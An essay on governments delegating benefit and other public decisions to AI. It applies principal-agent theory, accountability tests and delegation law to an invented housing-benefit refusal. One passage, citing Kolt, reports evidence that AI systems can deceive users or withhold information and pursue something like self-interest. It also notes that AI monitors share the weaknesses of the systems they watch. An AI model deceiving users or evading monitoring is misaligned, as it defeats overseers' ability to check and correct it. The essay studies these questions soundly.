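# Delegating public decisions to AI systems: can citizens judge, correct and withdraw the delegation?

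## What does it mean for citizens to delegate a decision to an AI system?

In politics, delegation means letting someone else decide on your behalf while you keep the right to hold them to account and to take the decision back. Representative democracy consists largely of such delegation. Millions of voters cannot meet to set the rate of a housing benefit, so they elect a parliament. Parliament leaves the running of the country to a government, and ministers leave most decisions to officials, who see the claims, permits and tax returns. Officials now hand part of their work to computer systems, some of them built with artificial intelligence (AI). A citizen who disagrees with the outcome may have to trace it back through each of these steps.

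Social scientists describe such arrangements with principal-agent theory, whose tools political scientists borrowed from the economics of insurance. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone decides, and who has the right to control the decision. The agent is whoever, or whatever, does the deciding. Most people in government are both: a minister is parliament's agent and the principal of the officials in her department. The citizens stand at the start of the whole sequence. (The word "agent" has a newer use as well. An "AI agent" is software that plans and acts by itself. It can be an agent in the older sense, but so can a plain program that works out tax bills.)

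The chain of delegation is the sequence that runs from voters to officials. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2003), a comparison of 17 West European countries since 1945, divides it into four steps: from voters to their representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet as a whole to its individual members, and from ministers to civil servants. At each step, those who are given a job should explain their actions to those who gave it to them.

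This is hard because the agent usually knows more than the principal, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. One form is hidden action, where the principal sees a result but not the conduct behind it. Suppose hospital waiting lists shorten in an election year. Voters cannot easily tell whether the minister hired more surgeons, benefited from a mild winter or changed the way hospitals count. An insurer has the same trouble with a policyholder who may have stopped locking the car. The temptation to take less care when nobody is looking is called moral hazard. Strøm (2000) judged parliamentary government well suited to keeping the wrong people out of office, but less reliable at preventing moral hazard once politicians are in office.

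Accountability exists to narrow that gap. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor must answer. The actor must give information about their conduct and reasons for it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a minister explaining a failed computer project to parliament gives its costs and dates as information and the case for starting it as reasons, and may face a call for her resignation as a consequence. Bovens included possible consequences in the definition because they distinguish being held to account from merely giving information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in getting wrongs put right.

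Under this definition, publishing documents does not by itself make a government accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine them. The forum also does not have to be the principal. For example, a court can overturn an official's decision even though it never delegated anything to that official.

Programs can supply information, and some produce text that reads like reasons, but they have no job or reputation to lose. So some person or body has to answer for their output, and it is not always obvious which.

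### One benefit claim, from statute to model

This invented case is set in a country whose law resembles Britain's. Denise, a warehouse worker on short hours, claims a housing allowance of £380 a month. The ministry has bought a system that checks each claim against address and bank records and scores from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the claimant has a partner whose income she did not declare. If the score is above 70, the official's screen shows the words "recommend refusal". Denise lives alone, but her brother gets his post at her flat. Her claim scores 78. An official with forty other files that day accepts the recommendation, and Denise receives a letter stating that her household income is too high.

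The letter has a statute behind it. Britain's real equivalent is the Social Security Act 1998. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that section 2 permits the use of computers in making benefit decisions but presumes that humans are responsible for operating them. Parliament passed the Act long before large language models existed. In Denise's country, a similar act gave the ministry its authority, the ministry chose a supplier, the supplier built the model, and staff at the local office found it on their screens one Monday.

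| Link | Part in choosing the AI system | What it can see | Who it answers to for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Passed the act that allows computers a part in decisions; chose no product | Yearly totals and whatever ministers report | Voters, at the next election |
| Minister and ministry | Decided to use AI, picked the supplier, signed the contract | Savings and error rates, if the contract provides for them | Parliament; the courts, if the scheme is unlawful |
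| Local office | None | The score and the recommendation, not the reason for them | Its managers; a tribunal, if Denise appeals |
| Supplier | Chose the type of model and the data it learned from | The design, and the score's ingredients if it keeps records | The ministry, under the contract |
| Model | None | The data fields for each claim | Nobody |

Denise sees only a letter. The official who must defend the refusal knows a number but not where it came from. The supplier's engineers could probably find out about the brother's post within an hour, but their contract is with the ministry and they have no duty to Denise.

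Giving work to a supplier does not automatically transfer legal responsibility for it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, states in its *Personal information charter* that its contractors usually process personal data on its behalf and that it remains responsible for ensuring they do so correctly. According to DWP's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2025), each department's principal accounting officer is also accountable to Parliament for the stewardship of the department's resources. But that is quite different from answering for Denise's £380. A ministry can be fully responsible on paper and still not know enough to give her a reason.

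DWP runs a real system similar to the invented one, but without an outside supplier. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the department paid 1.4 million of these in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the system, describes a machine-learning model (a program that has learned patterns from past cases) that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating. The department also mixes in referrals from a control group and does not reveal which referrals came from the model, so that staff do not lean towards refusal. This is a sensible guard against what went wrong in Denise's office, but it means that the only person who handles the request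 cannot explain why it was selected for review rather than somebody else's. A claimant can appeal against the decision in the ordinary way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model.

The people in a chain of delegation can also become less visible for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2025 Finland's parliament approved changes to the law governing Kela, the national benefits agency. One change removes claims specialists' names from benefit decisions, so claimants can no longer see from the decision who handled their claim. Kela says the changes will improve digital services and staff safety.

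### Four arrangements, and how far governments have gone

*Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35 of 36 member states, most of them wealthy, use AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one use it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in policymaking. The share using it in public services rose from 67% in the 2023 survey to 75% in the 2025 survey, in which Germany and the United States did not take part. These figures count countries rather than decisions, so a state with one chatbot can look the same as a state that uses AI to score every benefit claim.

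For the citizen it matters more what the AI does, and there are four arrangements worth keeping apart.

In Denise's case, AI advises an official. The advice can be very modest. Kela's system, for example, identifies the type of document a claimant has attached, converts the format and turns the pages the right way up before a specialist reads them. DWP's fraud model has more influence, since it determines whose request an employee will examine.

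AI, or simpler software, can also decide alone. An automated decision is one that software produces about a person without meaningful human judgement in that case. Finnish law uses a more formal test. *Instructions and support*, from Finland's public job-market service Työmarkkinatori, explains that under section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, a decision counts as automated if no natural person has reviewed and approved it. Denise's refusal might well fall outside that definition, because an official clicked "accept". Many disputes about "human involvement" start over whether such a click amounts to judgement.

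Kela, Finland's benefits agency, makes automated decisions when, for instance, the law adjusts a benefit rate, a register shows that a recipient has died, or a student qualifies for exactly the aid applied for. In its letters, Kela states that the decision was automatic and explains how to appeal. *Clear News* (2026), a translated February 2026 news bulletin in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, reported that about 20% of Kela's decisions were automated and that a new information system from the United States, costing almost €600 million, would raise the share to about 80%. By law, decisions on benefits that require discretion, such as social assistance, cannot be fully automated.

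Most of the cases on Kela's list seem to involve applying a fixed rule to a clear fact, which needs no AI in the modern sense. Andrew Western, a junior minister, told the British Parliament in January 2026 that DWP automates some decisions but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services. He said DWP tells people when a decision is automated and that they have a right to have a human review it (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). So in Britain's benefit system, at least, the software that decides alone is not the hardest to understand. That may change, but some of the obstacles have little to do with caution about AI. A 2026 inspectorate report, endorsed by Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, found room to automate more steps, but also found that the wording of benefit rules, a shortage of reliable digital data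 and old computer systems stood in the way. The inspectors warned that politicians may expect more than the agencies can deliver.

In a third arrangement, an AI agent handles a whole task. *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), by an OECD working group of officials from several governments, describes a person setting the goal and the limits while the system plans the steps and uses other tools to carry them out. In Denise's office, such an agent might request her bank records, write to her landlord, draft the refusal and cancel the payment, and an official would see the file only if something went beyond the limits. The working group thinks these capabilities are developing faster than the means of governing them.

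Use in 2026 is a mixture of plans, pilots and some early deployments. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) warned governments against launching pilots that never grow into services. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, credits agentic AI that scanned regulatory documents in Virginia with cutting permit processing times by nearly 80%. It also reports that Boston's chief information officer uses an agent to analyse city data. More than half of US federal agencies plan pilots. As described, neither the Virginia nor the Boston example involves an agent deciding a named person's claim, the step that would matter most to somebody like Denise.

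In the fourth arrangement, the AI works for one citizen. A full AI representative would deliberate, negotiate or vote for Denise, its only principal, with no parliament or ministry in between. Today's uses are more limited. People use AI to understand rules, fill in applications and write complaints. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions in which such help may have caused a surge of submissions. According to the paper, some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025.

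### Three tests

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) identifies the main points of strain when governments delegate to AI: assessability, contestability and dependency. All three can be used to test any of the four arrangements.

Assessability is whether the principal can find out how the system reaches its decisions and how good those decisions are. Denise needs to learn that a score counted against her and that an address record produced it. Voters need to know how often the system's scores are wrong, and whether officials made more or fewer mistakes without it. Governments often cannot tell them. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey reported measuring the impact of their AI systems in any form.

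Contestability is whether someone can challenge a decision and have it corrected. It includes a right of appeal, but an appeal does little to help a person who does not know what to argue. Denise has only her letter, so she might send in her own payslips again when a statement from her brother is what would help. She also needs a reviewer with the power to change the outcome and the time to consider more than the number 78.

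Dependency is the loss of the staff, skills or alternatives that a government would need to take the task back. Suppose the ministry let its experienced caseworkers go in the second year of the contract, and the claim records now exist only in the supplier's format. The ministry could still legally cancel the contract, but it would have no practical way to pay housing allowance the following week. Unlike assessability and contestability, dependency is better when there is less of it. It also tends to grow unnoticed while a system works well, because keeping spare caseworkers then seems wasteful.

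### Four levels of change

When people demand that citizens be able to "alter the delegation", they may mean any of four things, and each leads to a different conclusion about Denise's case.

The smallest change is to overturn one decision. Denise appeals, a tribunal accepts that she lives alone, and she gets her £380 a month. But the appeal doesn't change the system, so the next claimant whose brother collects his post at her flat gets the same letter.

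To spare that claimant, somebody has to change the system's rules. The ministry could drop the address records, raise the threshold from 70 to 90, or have the supplier retrain the model on better data. It can do this without a vote or an announcement, and Denise has no direct way to make it happen. DWP, for example, retrains its advances model if performance falls significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups. Successful appeals might inform either check, but the published record doesn't list them as a trigger for retraining.

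A larger step is revocation, in which the ministry ends the contract and either buys a system from another supplier or returns the claims to officials. Dependency matters most here, because the power to stop a system is only as useful as the alternative that is ready to take over. Few organisations seem to have prepared for revocation. PYMNTS reports that fewer than a third of US federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting down an AI agent.

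Finally, parliament can change the legal mandate, meaning the authority to delegate at all. It might amend the act to bar computer-generated scores from counting towards the refusal of a housing allowance. Finland's bar on fully automating discretionary benefits is a limit of this sort. If the statute stays as it is, a ministry that scraps one system can later order another. But a new statute normally applies only to future decisions, so Denise still has to win her appeal unless parliament also reopens old refusals.

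## Does principal-agent theory fit AI systems?

Economists built principal-agent theory around people, such as employees, managers and policyholders, who have their own wants and respond to pay and threats. The model that gave Denise a score of 78 has no wants. If the theory depends on those human traits, it may be a poor guide for a benefits ministry using such a model.

In 2005 the political scientist Gary Miller listed six assumptions behind the standard version of principal-agent theory. Wuttke and colleagues, who drew the tests of assessability, contestability and dependency from the theory, find that all six assumptions apply to AI in government. Some fit closely, but others fit only if interpreted loosely. It matters which ones fit closely because the theory's remedies depend on particular assumptions.

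### The six assumptions

In principal-agent theory, an agent's actions must affect the principal. A system that checks tax returns or flags benefit fraud clearly does, but its effects can be very uneven. Denise's refusal costs her £380 a month, while the average voter loses nothing. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) distinguishes harm to people who have some say in using an algorithm from harm to people who have none, and applies principal-agent theory only to those with a say. Denise had no say, and those who could correct the system (ministers, and behind them the voters) are mostly not the ones who suffer from its mistakes.

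Miller's second assumption is that the agent's actions are hidden, so the principal has to judge the agent by results. Wuttke and colleagues think AI makes this worse, since even trained administrators struggle to audit a complex machine-learning system. Dowding and Taylor, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separate three causes of the difficulty: a company may keep the system's workings secret, the people examining it may lack technical training, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. A contract can address secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, but complexity is harder to overcome.

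Software has one advantage over an official here, because an auditor with access can rerun Denise's file without her brother's post and see whether the score drops below 70. An official can't repeat a decision as if they had never seen the post. Judging from results is the bigger problem in her case, because if she never appeals a wrong refusal, the ministry may well count it as a prevented overpayment.

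In standard principal-agent theory, the agent also wants something different from the principal and will cut corners when it benefits from doing so. Wuttke and colleagues replace this motive with technical causes: biased training data, a badly specified model or a vague objective can make a system's output diverge from what the government intended. Dowding and Taylor still use the economists' term "opportunism" for such divergence, but they don't imply bad character. The divergence may come from a designer who put commercial interests ahead of the user's, or from an unintended bias.

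*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, describes a common way for this divergence to arise. A capable system is likely to achieve the goals its designers can measure at the expense of those they cannot. Suppose Denise's ministry pays the supplier for each pound of overpayment prevented, and nothing in the model's training penalises wrongful refusals. The supplier then has little reason to look for people like her. The divergence is therefore real, but economists' favourite remedy, paying the agent by results, works only on an agent that wants to be paid.

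The theory also requires a unified principal, a single actor who can settle the terms. Wuttke and colleagues identify this principal as the policymakers and senior administrators who decide whether to use AI and contract with its vendors, but elsewhere in the same paper they treat the public as the ultimate principal. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the first meets the theory's requirement, because a ministry can more or less act as a single actor and millions of voters cannot.

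The fifth assumption is that both sides know the rules of the game and that the agent responds to them rationally. This lets the principal predict how the agent will respond to an incentive. A manager who plans to offer a bonus for every closed file can foresee that staff will close the easy ones first, and can change the bonus before announcing it. Wuttke and colleagues count AI systems as rational in the limited sense that they maximise the objectives their developers specified. But they concede that developers and managers may understand the goal and still not know how the system will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The assumption then loses most of its value, which was to make the agent's behaviour predictable. The ministry has to rely on tests instead, and these cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. They presumably did not include brothers who collect their post at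 a sister's flat.

Finally, the theory assumes that the principal holds the bargaining power and offers terms that the agent can take or leave. Wuttke and colleagues list this as an assumption that applies, but then explain that it often doesn't, because outside vendors, standardised products and the loss of human expertise limit what a government can demand. In Denise's country, the ministry could choose among bidders before it signed. Two years later, with the caseworkers gone and the records in the supplier's format, the supplier can charge almost whatever it likes to retrain the model. A theory of a single contract, offered once, does little to explain that reversal.

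Economists' work on hidden action generally applies well to AI, and their warnings about bargaining power may be even more useful here than usual. Their work on incentives applies poorly, at least when the software itself is the agent.

### Why a more capable agent is harder to control

Wuttke and colleagues connect these difficulties to a dilemma that Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl described in 2020. Governments choose agents for their competence, but an agent that knows far more than the government is difficult to monitor or overrule. If the government instead controls the agent tightly, requiring it to ask permission at every step, the agent cannot make much use of that competence. If the gap in competence grows wide enough, power can pass to the agent, leaving the principal dependent on the body it was supposed to direct.

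Dowding and Taylor illustrate the problem with a car mechanic. A customer could watch every step to be certain of the work, but would then save hardly any time by hiring a mechanic. Similarly, if Denise's official investigated each recommendation properly, the ministry would gain little from having a score. Kolt cites three legal scholars who find it almost circular to ask people to supervise systems that are meant to outperform them.

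More human control does not always make decisions worse, though. Dowding and Taylor cite a 2019 study in which dermatologists and a neural network together classified suspected skin cancers more accurately than either did alone, and a 2021 study of lie detection in which accuracy fell when people could overrule the machine. Both studies used systems that are now old, and neither concerned a government office. They suggest that the effect of human control on accuracy varies with the task, so a ministry would have to measure it for housing claims rather than rely on results from medicine.

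Governments already adjust control to the task when they delegate to people. *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (2024) finds, using a dataset of EU agencies' formal independence, that principals vary an agency's independence depending on whether its job is to regulate, authorise, implement or inform. A ministry could treat software similarly, letting a system sort the post freely while keeping refusals under close control. But an agency's independence usually rests on a founding law that anyone can read, while how freely a computer system can act may depend on a setting that the supplier changes in an update.

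Wuttke and colleagues also describe "failure by success". Dependence on an AI system grows while it works well, so by the time it starts to go wrong, few people may be left who can notice or do the work themselves. Governments have lost expertise in this way through ordinary outsourcing.

### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers helps to show how these pressures interact. It follows an established approach that places decisions on a line and measures how far each one is from the right decision. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed delegation to a better-informed agent this way in 1977. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran later used a similar model to explain how much discretion the US Congress leaves to executive agencies. They argued that legislators delegate more when they are less certain what a policy will do, and less when the agency's aims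 differ from their own.

Suppose each housing claim needs a level of checking, x, between −1 (pay at once) and +1 (investigate fully), with all levels equally likely. If the ministry chooses level d, the loss is (d − x)². Because the error is squared, an error of 0.8 is four times as bad as an error of 0.4.

Officials in this example cannot see x, so their best option is to treat every claim alike and choose the middle, d = 0. Their average loss per period is then the average of x² between −1 and 1, which is 1/3.

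The AI system detects x exactly but is too strict by a fixed amount b, its bias. It chooses x + b, so its loss is b² on every claim. Delegating to it is better than leaving the claims with officials as long as b² is below the officials' loss of 1/3, or b is below about 0.58. At b = 0.4 the loss is 0.16, less than half the officials' loss. If the supplier then retrains the model and the bias drifts to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.64, almost twice the officials' loss.

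Taking the task back at that point saves 0.64 − 0.333 = 0.307 per period. If hiring and training new caseworkers costs 1, in the same units, the ministry recovers the cost in 1 ÷ 0.307, or about 3.3 periods. But the officials may have lost their skills. If the loss when they do the task has risen from 0.333 to 0.6, the saving shrinks to 0.04 and recovery takes 25 periods, which is probably longer than a minister would wait if a period is a year.

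Appeals are another possible solution. If they halve the AI system's loss, it falls from 0.64 to 0.32, slightly below the officials' original 0.333.

| Number | What it stands for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 or 0.64 | The system's loss before and after the drift, which the ministry has to be able to tell apart | Assessability |
| 1 | The cost of rebuilding the office | Dependency |
| 0.333 or 0.6 | The officials' loss with and without their old skills | Dependency |
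| 0.64 cut to 0.32 | The effect of appeals | Contestability |

Assessability affects all the rest, because the ministry will not consider taking the task back until it notices the drift. Four periods of unnoticed drift cost 1.23 more than the officials would have, which already exceeds the full cost of rebuilding.

The average loss of 0.32 with appeals could mean that half the claimants appeal and get exactly the right decision, while the other half still bear a loss of 0.64 each. A ministry that looks only at the average would see no problem and keep the system.

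A ministry can also set up a safeguard before anything goes wrong. Holmström proved that, in a setting like this one, the principal does best by letting the agent choose freely within an interval. For a system that is too strict by 0.4, the best limit is a ceiling of 0.6 on the level of checking. This reduces the loss only modestly at first, from 0.16 to about 0.117. If the bias then drifts to 0.8 with the same ceiling in place, the loss is about 0.352 instead of 0.64. The ceiling reduces the loss nearly as much as the appeals did, without any claimant having to write a letter. However, a few claims that deserve a full investigation won't get one.

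In a 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu includes a similar limit, called bounded scope, among five conditions for legitimate delegation. This could be a spending limit or a category of decisions for which the system needs fresh authorisation.

The example simplifies a good deal. Real officials can telephone Denise and ask who lives with her, but the example assumes they know nothing about her case. It also assumes that the AI system detects the right answer and then adds a constant, which real systems do not do. Denise's refusal came from a misread address record, which is closer to random error than to general strictness. If random errors add just 0.2 to the system's average loss, the initial figure rises from 0.16 to 0.36, and the ministry should never have delegated. By contrast, the assumed loss of 0.6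 for officials is harsh. Picking a level at random would give 0.667, so the assumption implies that officials have lost nearly all their ability to judge cases.

The ministry pays for rebuilding, but most of the benefit goes to claimants who would otherwise have had the wrong decision, so the ministry's budget may never recover the cost, even after 3.3 periods. The example also leaves out wages and waiting times, where software may do much better. It leaves out legal rights too, which a low average loss doesn't satisfy, and it assumes that each claim has one agreed right answer.

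### If software wants nothing, who is the agent?

Many lawyers would object to calling the model an agent. Kolt relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Under its definition, only an individual, an organisation, a government body or something else with legal capacity can be an agent. On that view, the supplier is the agent of Denise's ministry, and the model is the supplier's tool.

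The objection matters in practice because, as Kolt argues, the usual ways of keeping human agents in line work poorly on AI systems. A share of the profits does not motivate a program. Monitoring is expensive when a system works faster than people and at a far larger scale, and a second AI system used to watch the first has the same weaknesses. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software. Designers could perhaps build a system that pursues its own financial gain, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. The principal can still end the arrangement, though this may be costly where much depends on the system.

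Kolt adds that problems with AI agents often come from incompetence rather than bad motives. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense does so knowingly, whereas an automated customer service agent that misstates the company's policy in an unfamiliar case has failed at its task. Kolt notes limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue something like self-interest, and stronger evidence that they can deceive users or withhold information. For a scoring model like Denise's, incompetence is much more likely to be the problem.

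One reply is to apply the incentives to the system's supplier, which can lose a contract, pay damages and acquire a bad name. Sandri and Novelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, treat AI systems and their providers together as the agents. A rule in agency law fits this reading quite well. According to Kolt, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal consents or in an emergency, and stays responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. So if the supplier's model misreads an address, the supplier is responsible to the ministry for the error, and the ministry is still responsible for what the supplier does.

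But this makes the contract very important and brings back the old incentive problem, because a supplier paid according to the overpayments it prevents will build a system that prevents overpayments. Kolt also points out that private companies build the most advanced AI agents for profit, and that these agents do not by default show the undivided loyalty to users that the law expects of a human agent.

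The supplier is only one of several possible agents. *New development* (2026), an article in Public Money and Management, identifies three points in government where agency problems with AI arise. People delegate to AI systems when they use them, senior officials delegate to junior ones who work with AI, and governments delegate the building of a system to private firms. The article calls what can go wrong "delegation drift" and attributes it to wider gaps in information and to goals that no longer match.

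Denise's case has all of these. The official relied on a score he did not understand. His managers had given him forty other files that day, so he had little choice. And the ministry had bought a system without making sure that it could explain a result. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. A better model, for example, would not reduce the official's workload or change the contract. Anyone who wants to fix her case has to decide which of these relationships failed, and there may be more than one. It would also be unfair to hold the official responsible for all of it just because he was the last person to handle the file.

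Another reply accepts that software cannot be punished but denies that this matters so much. Mansbridge's *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* contrasts controlling agents through sanctions with choosing agents who already share the principal's aims. A voter who picks a candidate with the same convictions has less need to threaten the candidate afterwards. The representative still explains herself, but mostly to give an account or discuss the matter. Mansbridge adds that real motives are always mixed.

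A ministry that tests several systems on old claims and buys the one with the fewest wrongful refusals is selecting in this sense. It has one advantage over a voter, because it can test the candidates on thousands of cases before it appoints one. But selection depends on the agent staying much the same, and a supplier can retrain a model in a weekend, whereas people's convictions tend to change slowly. In the worked example, the ministry chose well at b = 0.4, but that choice did not help it at b = 0.8. So selection could replace much of the punishment, provided that the ministry repeats its tests after every change to the system.

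Together, the replies keep the theory usable by dividing the agent's role between the software and the people and companies around it. Citizens need to be able to assess the software and to hold the people and companies responsible. Confusion starts when someone substitutes one for the other, for instance when a ministry offers a technical description of the model instead of a person who will answer for the refusal.

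### A principal that disagrees with itself

Miller's assumption of a unified principal fit worst, and no change to the software will solve that problem. In *Principal-agent Theory and Representative Government*, Higgs makes the radical argument that even the finest and least corrupt representative cannot represent a large group of people who disagree about many things. In Higgs's view, the representative will serve the interests of some, and the law will force the rest to submit.

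This is an argument against representative government in general, with or without AI. The usual answer is that democracies do not need citizens to agree on policy, only on a procedure for deciding it. Elections and parliamentary votes turn many conflicting wishes into one instruction, and the losers can try again at the next election. Political scientists call a group that has to settle on one instruction this way a collective principal.

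As a side effect of the procedure, disagreement among the principals leaves more room for the agent, which matters for AI. *The Commission and its principals* (2009), a study of EU trade policy, suggests that answering to a collective principal strengthens the European Commission and tilts policy against parochial interests. The Commission's position produced that result, which some people will welcome but which no single government may have chosen.

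If half the citizens in the worked example want every claim checked 0.4 more strictly than x, and the other half 0.4 more leniently, a system with no bias imposes a loss of 0.16 on both groups. If the system is too strict by 0.4, the strict half lose nothing and the lenient half lose 0.64. The lenient half will call this a malfunction and demand that the ministry switch the system off, while the strict half will say that it finally works. Measuring b more accurately cannot settle the argument, because both groups may already agree on what the system does.

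Someone still has to choose the score at which the system recommends refusal, and that choice involves a judgment about justice. In Denise's office the threshold was 70. Assume that the score is the accurate percentage chance that a claimant has an undeclared partner. Among claimants who score exactly 70, seven in ten have one and three in ten do not. Refusing them all makes sense only if preventing seven wrong payments justifies three wrongful refusals. A threshold of 70 therefore implies that a wrongful refusal is 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a wrong payment, and a threshold of 90 implies that it is nine times as bad. Voters might hold strong opinions about that ratio, but quite possibly nobody asked them and 70 was the software's default.

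Sandri and Novelli (2026), in *How to Detect and Measure the AI Dangers to Democracy*, use principal-agent theory to identify where democratic control over AI is most likely to fail in three domains: public information, elections and public administration. For each domain they propose measurable indicators, which they combine with the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI (such as reliability, safety and fairness) from the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. They argue that democratic control depends chiefly on whether institutions can assess the systems to which they delegate.

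How severe a harm is and how much risk is acceptable are value judgements. According to Sandri and Novelli, current methods neither make these judgements explicit nor provide a way to handle them. The problem becomes acute when governments leave them to private vendors without saying so. Denise's ministry, for example, might measure the share of refusals that reviewers overturn. A figure of 12% would be useful, but the minister would still have to judge whether it was tolerable. If she had no view of her own, the supplier's default would become public policy. Sandri and Novelli leave this as a limitation for future work, but it seems more serious than that, since choosing among values is part of what citizens elect politicians to do.

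### Whom AI companies name as principals

A ministry that builds on a general-purpose language model also brings in instructions from the company that developed it. These companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including a ranking of the people whose instructions the models should follow.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions count, namely Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and others who build services on the model) and users. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, set out a similar order, with OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. The public is not a principal in either document. Both companies want their models to consider the interests of people outside the conversation and of society at large, but neither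 gives the public authority to instruct the models.

If Denise's ministry used such a model, the ministry or its supplier would be the operator and the official would be the user. Denise would be a third party. It is hard to see how a company could simply add the public to the list, since a model that obeyed anyone who claimed to speak for the citizens would be easy to abuse. The arrangement can be perfectly democratic if the operator is itself under democratic control. But it means that citizens reach the model only through the ministry, and that the company's own rules stand above whatever the ministry asks for. (Scoring models like the one DWP uses for benefit advances are a different kind of software, and these rules do not cover them.)

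Some of the scholarship has the same gap. Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation include authorisation that users can withdraw, oversight they can understand, a way to contest what the system does, and the preservation of their own skills. These conditions work well when someone uses an AI agent to book restaurants, because the user is also the principal. In a benefits office, the user and the principal are different people. The official could have every protection on the list while Denise, whose claim the system is processing, had none of them.

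### Delegates who are meant to be independent

Principals sometimes delegate in order to give up control. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes delegating for efficiency from delegating for credibility. A government that delegates for efficiency wants to save time or use someone's expertise, and it wants its instructions followed. When it delegates for credibility, it wants to limit its own control, so the delegate is closer to a trustee than to an agent. The standard example is an independent central bank. Because everyone knows that ministers may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, a promise of low inflation is more believable if ministers cannot give the bank orders.

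This reverses part of the worked example, where any bias was a loss. A trustee who gave in to the principal's every wish would be worthless. Some economists have recommended appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, which means deliberately choosing a nonzero b.

However, lawmakers who want a delegate to be independent of political pressure may still carefully define what it can do. Franchino (2002) tested Majone's distinction between trustees and ordinary agents on 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the European Commission. Statutory constraints were generally associated more with delegation for credibility, as to a trustee, than with delegation for efficiency, as to an ordinary agent, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

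There is some case for treating an AI system as a trustee, since it has no election to win and no prospect of a seat on a company's board. A parliament could conceivably ask it to draw constituency boundaries or forecast the deficit. But Denise's ministry delegated for efficiency, buying its system to process claims more cheaply, so it could not invoke the independence of a central bank to justify resisting an order to correct the system.

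Even for boundaries or forecasts, a system that is independent of ministers may still depend on its supplier. A central bank governor who refuses orders from the finance minister will also refuse them from a software company, but a model that ministers cannot alter may still change whenever its supplier issues an update. Parliament could prevent this by freezing the system and requiring a public vote on every change. The system would then be more like a formula in a statute than a trustee, because people appoint trustees to use their judgement when circumstances change.

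## Who authorises a government to hand decisions to AI?

In Denise's country, parliament passed an act that lets computers take part in benefit decisions, and the ministry decided how. No member of parliament voted for a system that scores claimants from 0 to 100, and few voters can have had one in mind. Ministers would probably reply that parliaments always pass general laws and leave the means to the government. Whether that reply is good enough is partly a legal question, and much of the relevant law predates the use of computers in these decisions.

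### May an agent pass its power on?

The maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, known to lawyers in many countries, means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. Parliament presumably has a reason for giving a power to a particular body, and its choice means little if that body can hand the power to anyone it likes. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to the case of a docker who had lost his registration, and with it his work. The law entrusted discipline to a board, but the board had left his case to a committee, so the Lords held that the committee's decision had no legal effect.

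A modern ministry could not function if the rule were applied strictly. The English courts addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter himself. Lord Greene answered that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each in person, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and for assigning the work to any official too junior to do it properly.

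Under the Carltona principle, the official isn't a delegate, so the maxim doesn't apply. The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Northern Irish politician, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

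It is much less clear that software can take the official's place. Lord Greene's practical argument applies even more strongly to a department with millions of claims than it did to a wartime ministry, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. But Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials, whom a minister can choose for their competence and who can use judgement. English courts do not seem to have extended the principle to a program that decides alone.

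Governments can often avoid the question by calling the software a tool. When an official uses a spreadsheet to add up a claimant's income, we still regard the official as making the decision. Denise's official clicked "accept", so on paper he decided. But English law expects someone who has a discretion to exercise it, and an official who accepts every recommendation without reading it has arguably failed to do so, because the score determined the outcome.

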